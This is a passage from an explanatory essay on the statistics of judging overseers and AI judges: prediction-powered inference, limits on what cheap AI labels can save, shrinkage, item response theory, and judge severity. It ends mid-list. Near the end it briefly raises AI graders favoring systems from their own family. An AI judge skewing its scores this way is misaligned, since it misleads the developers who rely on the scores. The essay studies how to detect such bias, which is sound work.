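The PPI estimate of 92% is unbiased but imprecise. Its margin is about 6.8 points because the eight-point correction comes from only 100 cases. The expert's 100 labels alone would give 90% with a margin of 5.9 points, so adding the 2,000 AI-labeled cases made the estimate less precise. Averaging the two estimates fixes this if the weight reflects how strongly scores based on the AI's labels correlate with scores based on the expert's. The best weight on the PPI estimate here is 0.4, which gives 90.8% with a margin of 5.0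 points. About 138 expert labels alone would give the same precision, so the AI labels add as much precision as about 38 more expert labels.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this into a way of planning a study. In the first stage an AI model rates every item, and in the second a person reviews a random subset. Kim starts from the number of human reviews that would be enough without any AI, n*, and asks how far AI ratings can reduce it. The answer depends on R², the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI ratings predict. With N items rated by the AI, the number of human reviews required is

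n = N(1 − R²) / (N/n* − R²).

If 200 human reviews would be enough on their own and R² is 0.7, adding 2,000 AI ratings reduces the number needed to 65. More AI ratings barely help after that, because the number cannot fall below 200 × (1 − R²), which is 60. When R² varies between types of item, Kim recommends reviewing more of the types that the AI predicts badly. In one example with two types and 500 items of each, the cheapest plan uses 33 reviews of the well-predicted type and 61 of the other.

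The planner must estimate R² beforehand, usually from a small pilot, and the estimate may be too high. If the pilot suggests 0.7 but the true value is 0.5, the 65 reviews are equivalent to only about 126 instead of the intended 200. Kim acknowledges this problem and suggests planning with a deliberately low R².

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) adapts PPI to small samples in a software package called evalstats. The package includes corrected versions of nine common statistical tests and gives no results with fewer than 15 human labels. Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each group in a comparison. In the simulations, AI scores were worth using when their squared correlation with human scores was at least 0.4, where adding them was about as useful as having one and a half times as many human labels. They added almost nothing when the squared correlation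 was below 0.2.

The strongest argument for correcting AI scores is an example with real data. Six AI judges graded 860 student essays on four topics, and Arawjo averaged their scores. On 120 essays, the average agreed with human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, which researchers conventionally call "substantial." Trained raters' scores for all 860 essays showed no significant difference between topics, but a standard test on the AI scores found a difference that would arise by chance only about twice in 10,000 times. The AI judges had scored one topic too high and another slightly too low. After correction, the difference disappeared. When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different random samples of human labels, the corrected test gave a false alarm 5% of the time, which is the intended rate.

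The same thing could happen in a comparison of overseers if the AI labels favored one overseer's habits. High agreement with humans offers less protection than one would expect. In Arawjo's simulations with 1-to-5 ratings, false findings were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because a more consistent judge has fewer random errors to hide its bias over many cases.

Like the textbook interval, PPI handles perfect scores badly. If the AI matches the human on all 30 labeled cases, the method assumes the AI never errs. Arawjo suggests adding two invented cases to each group, one with the AI wrong in each direction, and disclosing the addition.

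### The limit on what cheap labels can save

How much could a better method save? Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that in an important class of situations the answer is at most half of the true labels. They were thinking of AI judges that evaluate new AI models, but the theorem applies equally to an overseer whose verdicts someone scores against AI labels. It makes four assumptions:

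- each verdict is simply right or wrong, and so is each verdict's score against the AI label;
- the cases with true labels are a random sample;
- the method is unbiased and uses only the scores, not the content of the cases;
- the AI labels give the same score as the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the overseer is right.

For yes-or-no questions, the last assumption means that the AI labels are no more accurate than the overseer.

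The proof first shows that no method meeting the second and third assumptions can beat PPI with the best weight. Even with unlimited AI labels, PPI can multiply the effective number of true labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of scores. The proof then shows that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under the last assumption, so the multiplier can't exceed 2.

Suppose the overseer and the AI labels are each right 90% of the time. The multiplier is highest when, in every 100 cases, the AI labels correctly mark all ten of the overseer's errors as wrong and make their own ten errors on verdicts that were right. Even then, half of the 20 verdicts the AI labels mark as wrong are right, so the squared correlation is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8.

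An AI labeler can have high agreement with the true scores without reducing the number of verdicts that need checking. If it marked a random tenth of this overseer's verdicts as wrong, it would match the true score 82% of the time but provide no information about which verdicts were actually wrong.

Kim's example therefore looks optimistic for strong overseers, because right-or-wrong verdicts cannot reach an R² of 0.7 when the AI labels are no more accurate than the overseer. At 0.5, the theoretical maximum in that case, the same study would need about 105 human reviews instead of 65.

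In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues tested leading models of the time as judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. The multiplier stayed below 2 except when strong models evaluated a much weaker one. Letting the judge give probabilities instead of verdicts raised the multiplier somewhat, but not above 2 when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

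The judges in those experiments are now old, but the limit depends on relative accuracy, so better AI models don't remove it if the overseers improve too. Better models could still make a big difference to the records of human overseers. If the AI labels contain half as many errors as the overseer's verdicts, the limit rises from 2 to 4, and with a quarter as many errors it rises to 8. Larger gains are also possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one. Sampling different types of case at different rates can help too, but Dorner and colleagues found that the gain rarely exceeded a factor of two for the strongest models.

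Another option is to use a method that may be biased. *Metric Match* does this for a related problem, estimating how strongly an AI judge's scores correlate with human ones. It draws 20 random subsets of the cases and calculates how well the judge agrees with other AI models on each. People then label the subset where this agreement is closest to the agreement across all the cases. The average error was 18.7% lower than with a randomly chosen subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer labels to reach the same error.

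Those are averages over many trials, and a developer normally gets only one. *Metric Match* beat random selection in 53.8% of single trials, and with 50 labels it won no more than about half the time. It also doesn't sample cases at random, which PPI and ordinary confidence intervals require. It may suit someone who wants a quick estimate from ten labels, but a developer who needs a margin of error should label randomly chosen cases.

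## Picking the best overseers from many candidates

A confidence interval is meant for an overseer chosen before anyone saw the results. Developers often test several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. That score is usually too high, because the winner is probably better than most of the others but probably also had good luck.

Suppose 20 candidates all have a true accuracy of 85%, and each judges 50 cases. Their scores will differ by chance, and the best score will average about 94%. On new cases, the candidate with that score can still expect to score 85%. With 200 candidates, the best score would average about 97%. Longer records reduce this overestimate, so if each of the 20 candidates judged 500 cases, the best score would average about 88%.

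The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new cases and ignore the original score. The new score is an unbiased estimate because it was not used to choose the winner.

### The lie-detection wizards

The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman screened about 12,000 professionals for the ability to detect lies, which most people do only slightly better than chance. They used three tests of ten items each. By 2004 they had found 29 people they called "wizards," who got nine or more items right on the first test and eight or more on at least one of the others.

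In 2007 Charles Bond and Ahmet Uysal calculated how many people would qualify as wizards without any special talent. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer has about a 1.1% chance of getting nine or more right out of ten, and about an 11% chance of getting eight or more on at least one of two further tests. Among 12,000 coin-tossers, about 15 would qualify. If the 12,000 instead had the accuracy that earlier studies found in ordinary students, about 70 would qualify, more than twice as many as O'Sullivan and Ekman found.

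These figures assume that everyone who did well enough on the first test went on to take the other two. But O'Sullivan and Ekman decided whom to invite from people's own reports of their first score, and Bond and Uysal didn't know how many people had finished all three tests. They therefore also worked out how many people would have had to finish for luck to produce 29 wizards. At students' accuracy, it would take only 114, because about one person in four would do well enough on the later tests. That many could quite plausibly have finished, since about 280 of the 12,000 people would get nine or ten right on the first test if they all had 55% accuracy. Luck could therefore explain all 29 wizards, although Bond and Uysal accepted that some people might really have the talent.

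O'Sullivan replied that expert lie detectors are real, and compared them to Tiger Woods rather than to unicorns. A rare talent would indeed show up only in a very large screening. But people believe in Tiger Woods because he kept winning, and three ten-item tests can show little repeated success. The project later reported 50 wizards among about 20,000 people. This adds little evidence of real talent, because the rate is almost the same as before and luck would also produce wizards at a steady rate.

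A better argument for O'Sullivan's side is that many laboratory tests use trivial lies, which may hide real skill. *Police lie detection accuracy* (2009), which O'Sullivan co-wrote, reviewed 23 studies of 31 police groups in eight countries. Police were significantly more accurate when the liars were personally involved or had a lot to gain or lose. But this result compares the average accuracy of groups, so it doesn't show that a few individuals are far better than everyone else.

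Retests are more informative, and their results are mixed. In *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009), university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. Their scores were highly consistent when the clips showed children answering yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, but had no significant correlation between sessions when the clips showed adults giving true or invented accounts. The researchers ruled out the speakers' age and the interview style as the reason for this difference.

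*It's the deceiver, not the receiver* found that 117 people averaged 55.7% accuracy at detecting lies, and their scores were too unreliable to distinguish good judges from bad ones. But the speakers differed reliably in how easy they were to catch. If this holds generally, a person with a high score may just have judged some bad liars.

The best evidence for real lie-detection wizards comes from an experiment in which researchers showed students and law enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. They identified two correctional officers who scored over 80%, and on a retest the officers' accuracy was 90%. If the original scores had been mostly luck, they should have fallen on the retest. Still, this is only two people, and their repeat success would be less impressive if the researchers had retested many high scorers.

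A longer retest could have settled most of the original dispute. Suppose O'Sullivan and Ekman had given everyone who passed the first test 50 new items and required 40 correct answers. Someone with 55% accuracy would have passed less than one time in a thousand, so probably no one would have been labeled a wizard through luck. Someone with 80% accuracy would have passed 58% of the time, so the retest would have missed some real experts, but those who passed would have been much more credible.

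### Reliability and shrinkage

*Reliability* is the share of the differences between overseers' scores that reflects real differences in skill, not chance. It can be calculated from two quantities. One is how much skill varies between candidates, measured by its standard deviation, s. The other is the luck in each score, which has a variance of about p(1 − p)/n for candidates with average accuracy p and n cases each. Luck is unrelated to skill, so the two variances add up to the variance of the scores, and

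reliability = s² / (s² + p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose candidates' true accuracy averages 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Then s² is 0.0025 and p(1 − p) is 0.1275, so skill and luck contribute equally to the differences in scores at 51 cases, where reliability is 0.5. Reaching 0.8 takes about 204 cases, and reaching 0.9 takes about 460. Finalists who have passed a good screening test are more alike, so choosing between them is harder than the screening itself. If their standard deviation is only 2 points, it takes about 320 cases just to reach 0.5.

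Reliability is also the correlation to expect between two equally long records of the same overseers on similar cases, which is why psychologists estimate it by testing the same people twice. If a group's scores on one test don't predict their scores on the next, the reliability is near zero, and picking the top scorer is not much better than picking at random.

*Shrinkage* uses reliability to correct an individual's score, by pulling it toward the group average. Imagine a graph of many overseers with observed score on the horizontal axis and true skill on the vertical axis. The slope of the best-fitting line is the covariance of skill and score divided by the variance of the scores. Because luck is unrelated to skill, that covariance is just s², so the slope equals the reliability. The best estimate from the line is

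estimated skill = group average + reliability × (score − group average).

Suppose a judge gets 48 of 50 cases right, in a group that averages 85% with a standard deviation of 5 points. The judge's score of 96% is 11 points above average. Reliability at 50 cases is just under 0.5, so the estimate of the judge's true accuracy is 85% plus about 5.4 points, or roughly 90%. That is also the expected score on another 50 cases. Extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, which is called *regression to the mean*. A developer who doesn't expect this may think a new overseer has become careless, when the original score was lucky.

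Shrinkage can change which candidate ranks first when records differ in length. In the same group, a candidate with 10 right out of 10 has an estimated skill of about 87%, and one with 93 right out of 100 has about 90%, so the second is the better choice despite the lower raw score.

Shrinkage also corrects for picking the top scorer from many candidates, provided the group average and standard deviation are right and skill roughly follows a bell curve. In the example of 20 equally skilled candidates, skill doesn't vary, so reliability is zero and every candidate's estimate is the group average of 85%, whatever they scored.

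But developers have to estimate the standard deviation of skill. They can do this by subtracting the expected variance of luck from the variance of the scores. If 20 candidates have judged 50 cases each and their scores have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, the variance is about 50. Luck accounts for about 25 of that, leaving 25 for skill, or a standard deviation of 5 points. With only 20 candidates, this estimate is rough and could easily have come out at 3 or 6.

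The choice of comparison group also matters. A specialist who applies along with a hundred amateurs should be compared with other specialists if their average is known, because shrinkage would otherwise pull the specialist's score toward an average that doesn't apply. Selection sometimes works well. Forecasters chosen as "superforecasters" for their past accuracy remained more accurate than other forecasters afterward.

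### Thirty-six debates without an error

In the New York University debate experiment, the top two judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them. Every judge in the top half was at least 90% accurate, while accuracy over all the human debates was 84%. Michael and colleagues, who ran the experiment, take this as evidence that judges vary in skill.

Two judges with 84% accuracy, named in advance, would get 36 out of 36 only about once in 500 attempts. But the researchers identified the top two after seeing the results, so we should ask how often any two of the judges would do this well.

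Suppose 19 judges, all with exactly 84% accuracy, each judged 18 debates. Each would have about a 4% chance of a perfect record, and at least two would have perfect records about one time in five. Perfect records would then be fairly ordinary, even though they look like strong evidence of skill.

The real experiment was smaller, with 19 participants and 154 human debates, or about eight per participant. A judge who is right 84% of the time would get all eight right a quarter of the time. The top two judges averaged 18 debates, so their records are more impressive than a typical perfect record would be, but they don't show that these judges can't make mistakes.

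Another reason to suspect some luck is that Michael and colleagues estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had doubtful official answers. A judge at that limit would get 36 out of 36 only about 6% of the time. The true limit may be higher, since participants could sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind.

The top two judges are probably less skilled than their perfect records suggest. If the judges' true skill has a standard deviation of 5 points, 18 debates give a reliability of only 0.25, and a judge with a perfect record has an estimated skill of 88%. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the estimate rises to 93%. Both estimates are above average, so it would still make sense to choose these two judges for the next debate, but it would be a mistake to plan on 100% accuracy.

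### Spending labels on the close contenders

Giving every candidate the same number of cases wastes effort on those who are clearly worse than the leaders. Good methods test every candidate on a few cases, then concentrate on those who could still be the best. Finding the best of several options with as few trials as possible is called *best-arm identification*, after the gambler's problem of finding which slot machine, or "one-armed bandit," pays best.

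One such method drops the worse half of the candidates after each round. Suppose a developer has 16 candidates and can afford 1,280 verdicts. An equal split would give each candidate 80 cases. The developer could instead run four rounds of 320 verdicts:

| Round | Candidates | New cases each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 | 8 | 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 160 |

The two finalists would finish with 300 cases each, so the developer could compare them much more precisely. But the developer might eliminate a good candidate early. A candidate who is right 90% of the time in the long run has about a 13% chance of getting 16 or fewer of the first 20 cases right, which might be too few to stay in.

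This method needs fewer verdicts but not necessarily fewer labels. If all the candidates judge the same cases, an equal split needs only 80 labeled cases, while the four rounds need 300. The method therefore suits human candidates, whose time is expensive. With AI judges, verdicts are usually cheap but correct labels are expensive, so it makes more sense to collect every judge's verdict on every case and be selective about which cases to label.

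Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, developed a method of this kind called Select-LLM. It chooses between AI models that answer questions, not between judges. Every model answers all the questions, and the method starts by giving each model an equal probability of being the best. It then repeats three steps:

1. Find the question on which the models most likely to be the best give the least similar answers.
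2. Ask an expert for the correct answer to that question.
3. Raise the probability of models whose answers were close to the expert's, and lower the others.

The same idea should work for judges who give pass-or-fail verdicts. Let w be the probability that the best judge is among those who would pass an output, and 1 − w the probability that the best judge is among those who would fail it. The rule selects the case with the smallest w² + (1 − w)², which is the case with w closest to one half. It would therefore favor cases that split the serious contenders evenly.

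Durmazkeser and colleagues tested Select-LLM on 23 datasets with 156 models. It beat the strongest alternative on every dataset. It needed up to 81.8% fewer labels to find the best model, and up to 84.78% fewer to find one close to the best. Those are the largest savings, so savings on a typical task should be smaller.

Select-LLM also doesn't remove the winner's luck. The experiments defined the best model as the one that scored highest on the whole pool of 200 to 1,000 questions. Select-LLM finds that model with fewer labels, but the model may have topped the pool partly by chance. The labeled questions are also unusually divisive, so a judge's score on them would be a poor estimate of its accuracy on ordinary ones.

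### Keeping the whole panel

A developer who can use several judges may not need to choose just one. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) argues against the usual practice of keeping only the most accurate AI judges. Li's aim differs slightly from that of most selection procedures, because the panel has to give a good estimate of the probability that one answer is better than another, not just choose the better answer.

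A judge who is usually wrong can still be useful if the developer knows the judge's record. Suppose a judge is wrong 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and an output is equally likely to be good or bad. If the judge says the output is good, there is a 70% chance that it is bad. The developer can reverse the judge's verdicts and be right 70% of the time. Only a judge who is right exactly half the time provides no useful information.

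If the judges' errors are independent, the correct way to combine their verdicts is to weight each judge by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the judge's accuracy. This weight is about 0.85 for a judge who is right 70% of the time and −0.85 for one who is right 30% of the time. Suppose two judges with 80% accuracy disagree, so their votes cancel out. If a third judge with 30% accuracy then says "good," the probability that the output is good falls from 50% to 30%.

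Li proves that, if the developer knows how to interpret every judge's verdicts, adding a judge can never make the best possible probabilities worse on average, because the developer can ignore a judge who adds nothing. But in practice, someone has to estimate the judges' accuracy from labeled cases, and errors in those estimates can outweigh the benefit of adding a weak judge.

Li tested the approach on four benchmarks made up of pairs of answers, one of which was known to be better. In each test, half the pairs served to estimate the judges' accuracy and to calibrate the panel, which means adjusting its probabilities to match how often it was right. The other half served to measure the result. The score was *log loss*, the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer), so lower is better:

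| Benchmark | Judges | Pairs | Log loss, all judges | Log loss, top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeBench | 38 | 350 | 0.016 | 0.019 |
| RewardBench | 104 | 2,985 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| RewardBench 2 | 174 | 1,865 | 0.006 | 0.013 |
| LLMBar | 53 | 419 | 0.012 | 0.014 |

The full panel beat the top three and the top five on all four benchmarks, and it beat the top ten on all of them except LLMBar.

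But these results look too good. A log loss of 0.016 means that the JudgeBench panel typically gave the correct answer a probability of about 98%, yet before calibration the panel chose it only 74% of the time. In another of Li's tests, calibration raised the accuracy of a simple majority vote on JudgeBench from 70.4% to 100%. Calibration only rescales a single score for each pair, so it shouldn't be able to find nearly all the pairs that the judges got wrong.

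The likely explanation is that almost all the pairs had the same correct label, for example because the better answer was always listed first. Calibration could then learn to predict that label every time, almost regardless of the judges' verdicts. If so, the benchmark results are not good evidence for keeping weak judges, though Li's mathematical argument doesn't depend on those results.

Selection did better in the results without calibration, which don't have this problem. On JudgeBench, the top five judges together were right 79.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for all 38. On RewardBench, the figures were 95.9% and 93.6%. The smaller panels also had better log loss on both benchmarks. If the judges had made independent errors and Li had known their exact accuracy, adding the weaker judges could not have reduced the panel's accuracy.

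Correlated errors are probably much of the reason. Suppose a panel has one judge with 90% accuracy and five copies of a judge with 65% accuracy. The good judge has a weight of 2.2 and each copy has a weight of 0.62, so the five copies have a combined weight of 3.1 and always outvote the good judge, even though they amount to one opinion. Li addressed this problem on JudgeBench by grouping the 38 judges into nine families and keeping one judge from each. The full panel still had the lower log loss, at 0.0157 against 0.0185, but that comparison used the same doubtful calibration step.

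Using weak judges also requires labeled cases, especially when their accuracy is near 50%. About 20 cases are enough to put an accuracy of 30% two standard errors below chance, but an accuracy of 45% needs about 400. With fewer cases, a developer can't be confident about whether to reverse the judge's verdicts. Li limits the error from small samples by adding one right and one wrong verdict to every judge's record before calculating its weight, a form of shrinkage toward 50%. A judge with three right out of three then counts as having 80% accuracy instead of 100%, which would give it infinite weight.

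Reversing a bad judge's verdicts is also risky if nobody knows why the judge is wrong. A judge that prefers longer answers will be wrong most of the time on a test where the better answers happen to be short. If the better answers are long in later cases, the judge will be right most of the time, and reversing its verdicts will make them wrong. Li's practical advice is more cautious than the theory and says developers should filter out judges who are reliably worse than chance.

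## Adjusting a record for the difficulty of its cases

Suppose two overseers look for bugs in computer programs. One finds the bug in 90% of a set of easy programs, and the other finds it in 70% of a set of hard ones. The second may well be the better overseer despite the lower accuracy. Testing each overseer on more programs from the same set won't show which is better, because we still won't know how much harder the second set is. *Item response theory* (IRT), a family of statistical models that psychologists developed for exams, addresses this problem by estimating each person's skill and each question's difficulty together.

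### The Rasch model and its extensions

The simplest of these models is the *Rasch model*. It puts skill and difficulty on one scale, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between them:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(skill − difficulty))).

An overseer whose skill equals a case's difficulty is right half the time. The chance of being right rises to 73% when skill is one unit above the difficulty, 88% at two units, and 95% at three.

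Rearranging the formula gives skill = difficulty + ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)). If the easy programs have a difficulty of 0, the first overseer's skill is ln(0.9 / 0.1), or 2.20. If the hard programs are 2 units harder, the second overseer's skill is 2 + ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 2.85, so the second is more skilled. We would expect the second to score about 95% on the easy programs and the first to score about 55% on the hard ones. But if the hard programs were only 1 unit harder, the second overseer's skill would be 1.85, and the first would be more skilled.

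The Rasch model assumes that every case separates strong overseers from weak ones equally well. The *two-parameter model* drops this assumption by multiplying the gap between skill and difficulty by a number for each case, called its *discrimination*. If one overseer's skill is one unit above a case's difficulty and another's is one unit below, a discrimination of 2 means they are right 88% and 12% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, they are right 62% and 38% of the time, so results on the case are much weaker evidence of who is better. A negative discrimination means that better overseers get the case wrong more often, which is a good reason to check its label.

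Overseers who give ratings raise another problem, because some score harder than others. This tendency is called *severity*. The *many-facet Rasch model* estimates it separately from the quality of the work:

ln(P(score c + 1) / P(score c)) = quality − severity − threshold for that step.

If one overseer is a unit more severe than another, their odds of giving the higher of two neighboring scores are lower by a factor of 2.7. Severity is different from lack of skill, because an overseer who marks everything ten points too low can still rank the work perfectly, and anyone who knows about the ten points can add them back.

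### Linking separate records

A computer fits these models by searching for the skills and difficulties that make the observed verdicts most probable. It can start with rough skill estimates from raw accuracy, use them to estimate each case's difficulty, use those difficulties to improve the skill estimates, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. Only the gaps between skill and difficulty affect the predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary, and researchers usually set the average difficulty to zero.

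The same arbitrariness is a problem when two groups of overseers have judged no cases in common. Adding 2 to every skill and every difficulty in the second group changes no prediction, so we can't tell from the verdicts whether that group had harder cases or weaker overseers. The two bug-finders have this problem, so nothing in their own records supports the figure of 2 units.

*Linking* solves this by using cases that both groups judged, or overseers who judged cases from both sets. Suppose a third overseer finds 88% of the bugs in the easy programs and 50% of those in the hard ones. On the scale ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), these are 1.99 and 0, so the hard programs are about 2 units harder. But the link has its own margin of error. If each of the four percentages comes from 100 programs, the second bug-finder's lead of about 0.65 has a standard error of 0.54, so there may be no lead.

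Random assignment is an alternative to linking. It gives each overseer cases that are equally difficult on average, although short records can still differ by luck.

### Which cases teach the most

About 70% of the uncertainty in that comparison (measured as variance) comes from the two records on easy programs, even though they contain the same number of cases as the other two. In the Rasch model, a case that an overseer gets right with probability p carries p(1 − p) units of *information* about skill, and the standard error of the skill estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Information is highest when p is 50%:

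| Chance of being right | Information, relative to 50% | Cases needed for a standard error of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 44 |
| 80% | 64% | 69 |
| 90% | 36% | 123 |
| 95% | 19% | 234 |
| 99% | 4% | 1,122 |

Cases that an overseer gets right 95% of the time provide about a fifth as much information about skill as cases with a 50% success rate, so a record of the easier cases must be about five times as long to measure skill equally precisely. This is consistent with the earlier result that an accuracy near 95% takes fewer cases to measure than one near 80%, because that result used margins in percentage points, and a percentage point reflects a larger difference in skill near the top of the scale. The difference in skill that separates 95% from 96% on easy cases would produce a gap of about six points on cases that overseers get right half the time.

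These figures assume that an overseer can't get a case right by guessing, but a guess on a pass-or-fail verdict is right half the time. A *three-parameter model* allows for this by adding a minimum chance of success. With a minimum of 50%, the most informative cases are those an overseer gets right about 81% of the time, and cases it gets right 95% of the time provide a little under half as much information. Easy cases are still a poor way to compare overseers on pass-or-fail verdicts, but the gap between them and the most informative cases is smaller than the table suggests.

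Proficiency tests for fingerprint examiners are an extreme example of easy cases. *Psychometric Analysis of Forensic Examiner Behavior* (Luby, Mazumder and Junker, 2019) reports that a typical test has 11 or 12 comparisons and 300 to 500 participants, most of whom get everything right. Non-examiners can take some of these tests too, and their answers generally look no different from the experts'. Such a test can catch someone who is incompetent at easy comparisons, but it can't rank the people who pass.

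### Fingerprint examiners with different cases

Luby and colleagues applied the Rasch model to a much harder test, the FBI's "Black Box" study, in which 169 examiners compared fingerprints of the kind found at crime scenes with prints from known people. Each examiner received about 100 pairs from a pool of 744, so two examiners with the same score could have faced quite different cases. Because the examiners' sets overlapped, the model could estimate everyone's skill on one scale.

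Examiners with higher raw scores generally had higher estimated skill, and adjusting for difficulty led to much the same overall conclusions as raw error rates. But among examiners who had scored between 94% and 96%, estimated skill varied substantially, partly because some had judged harder pairs. The adjustment seems to have mattered most for examiners whose raw scores were nearly tied. It could still decide whom a developer chooses from a strong group.

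The skill estimate in this analysis mostly measures how well examiners avoid missing true matches, because most of their errors were of that kind. Leaving out inconclusive answers, examiners wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of the cases where there was one, and wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of the cases where there wasn't. One examiner who had declared a false match still received a relatively high estimate for missing few true ones, though a court would probably care more about the false match.

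Inconclusive answers are a bigger problem. They made up 4,907 of the 17,121 responses, and the Rasch analysis treated them as missing. This is harmless only if an examiner's decision to answer is unrelated to whether the answer would have been right. But examiners presumably say "inconclusive" when they are most likely to be wrong, so the estimates may overstate the skill of those who say it often. Similarly, Khan and Carriquiry (2022) found in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* that examiners who made a disproportionate number of errors also left a disproportionate number of questions blank. In simulations, ignoring this could lead to gross underestimates of the error rate.

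Luby and colleagues also tried a model that breaks each response into a series of decisions, such as whether the print is usable, which way the evidence leans and whether to commit to a conclusion. Each decision has its own Rasch model. Examiners differed considerably in how readily they called a print unusable or committed to an answer, even after the model adjusted for the prints they saw. The model can also help identify unusual caution. One examiner answered "inconclusive" on a pair from different people, although the model estimated a 78% chance that this examiner would correctly rule out a match. The same approach would suit AI overseers that may answer "unsure" or pass a case to someone else.

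The FBI data suggest that asking examiners how hard a case was, though simpler, wouldn't measure difficulty well. Some examiners consistently rated cases harder than other examiners did, and this had no apparent relationship to their skill.

An overseer's threshold for raising a flag can matter as much as skill. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* models fingerprint examiners who are about 500 times as likely to declare a match when two prints have the same source as when they don't. If the examiners' skill stayed the same but they became slightly more willing to declare a match, by a quarter of a standard deviation on the model's scale of evidence, that ratio would fall to about 250, and each declared match would be half as strong as evidence.

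### AI judges and the wording of the prompt

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used another model for ratings, the *graded-response model*:

P(score of k or more) = 1 / (1 + exp(−discrimination × (quality − threshold for k))).

Seven AI models judged summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images. Each judge worked with four versions of its instructions: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks and one with a few words replaced by synonyms. The statistical model gave each version its own discrimination and thresholds but held the quality of the judged work constant.

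Choi and colleagues then checked whether the judge's precision depended on the wording. For each wording, they measured how much the estimated quality varied among items with the same score, and they accepted a difference of up to 10% between wordings. They also required a reliability of at least 0.7. None of the seven judges passed both checks on every criterion. GPT-4o came close on summaries, passing on relevance, consistency and fluency but not on coherence.

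The two checks can give opposite results. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged images, its reliability was at least 0.92, but its precision varied between versions by 100% or more. A developer who tested only one wording would have seen only the high reliability. Even a judge that passes both checks could be consistently rewarding the wrong thing, because this analysis estimated quality from the judge's own scores.

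More detailed instructions often made judges more consistent. When GPT-4o judged the naturalness of conversations, its variation between versions fell from 28% to 10% with detailed instructions, and to 1% when it also reasoned step by step. But adding step-by-step reasoning to detailed instructions made the smaller GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria, so a developer can't assume that a fix for one judge will work for another.

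### Severity in essay scoring

AI essay graders differed greatly in severity in one audit. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI models grade 977 Brazilian student essays three times each, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Sunkavalli fixed the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The most lenient model, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human scores on average, while the most severe, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points between the two models.

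Choosing a judge in the usual way, by its correlation with human scores, would barely have revealed this. All 12 judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, and the most and least severe had 0.50 and 0.53. Correlation ignores severity, because subtracting 189 points from every score leaves it unchanged. Trained people seem to differ far less in severity. On four sets of English essays, two trained raters differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale or less, while the AI judges spanned 15% to 33%. This exaggerates the contrast, since 11 judges will usually span a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of the AI judges' severity was still 8 to 15 times the standard deviation implied by the two human raters.

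Severity matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays in the sample, meaning they passed by the human score but failed by the model's. Sunkavalli used 100 essays with human scores to estimate the model's severity and corrected for it. Wrongful fails dropped to 10%, but wrongful passes rose from 1% to 16%. The correction removed the average error without making the model much better at identifying which essays deserved to pass.

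Having a judge grade the same essay several times made its scores more stable but didn't correct its severity. Severity also shifted by up to 0.79 standard deviations of the human scores when judges gave the same essays one overall score instead of five separate ones. A correction for severity should therefore come from the same grading task that the overseer will do in use.

Changing the version of a judge often changed its severity:

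| Old version | New version | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. A school that moved from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its students' average fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Some changes raised scores and others lowered them, so a developer couldn't have predicted the correction from earlier updates.

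Agreement with humans changed along with severity in four of the five comparisons. Sunkavalli had expected agreement to stay the same, which would have hidden the shift in severity from anyone monitoring agreement. Monitoring severity directly still worked better, because it showed how far the scores had moved and in which direction. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts with at least 86% power, while the smallest shift took about 100 essays.

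Sunkavalli also tested the prediction that correcting for severity could change which judge agreed best with the human scores, and found no reversal larger than chance could produce. The test could have detected only fairly large reversals, so smaller ones remain possible. So far, there is much stronger evidence that severity distorts scores than that it leads developers to choose the wrong judge.

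### Separating severity from favoritism

A judge that is equally harsh on two AI systems can still compare them fairly. But if it scores one system's answers 20 points too low and the other's correctly, the comparison is wrong by 20 points. A developer therefore needs to know whether a judge's errors depend on whose work it is judging.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has proposed a way to find out. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, predict each score from a sum of effects. One effect is for the grader and another is for the AI system that wrote the answer. The developer can add further effects to answer particular questions:

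- an effect for each combination of grader and system shows whether a grader favors some systems, such as those from its own family;
- an effect for each question shows whether some questions get low scores from everyone;
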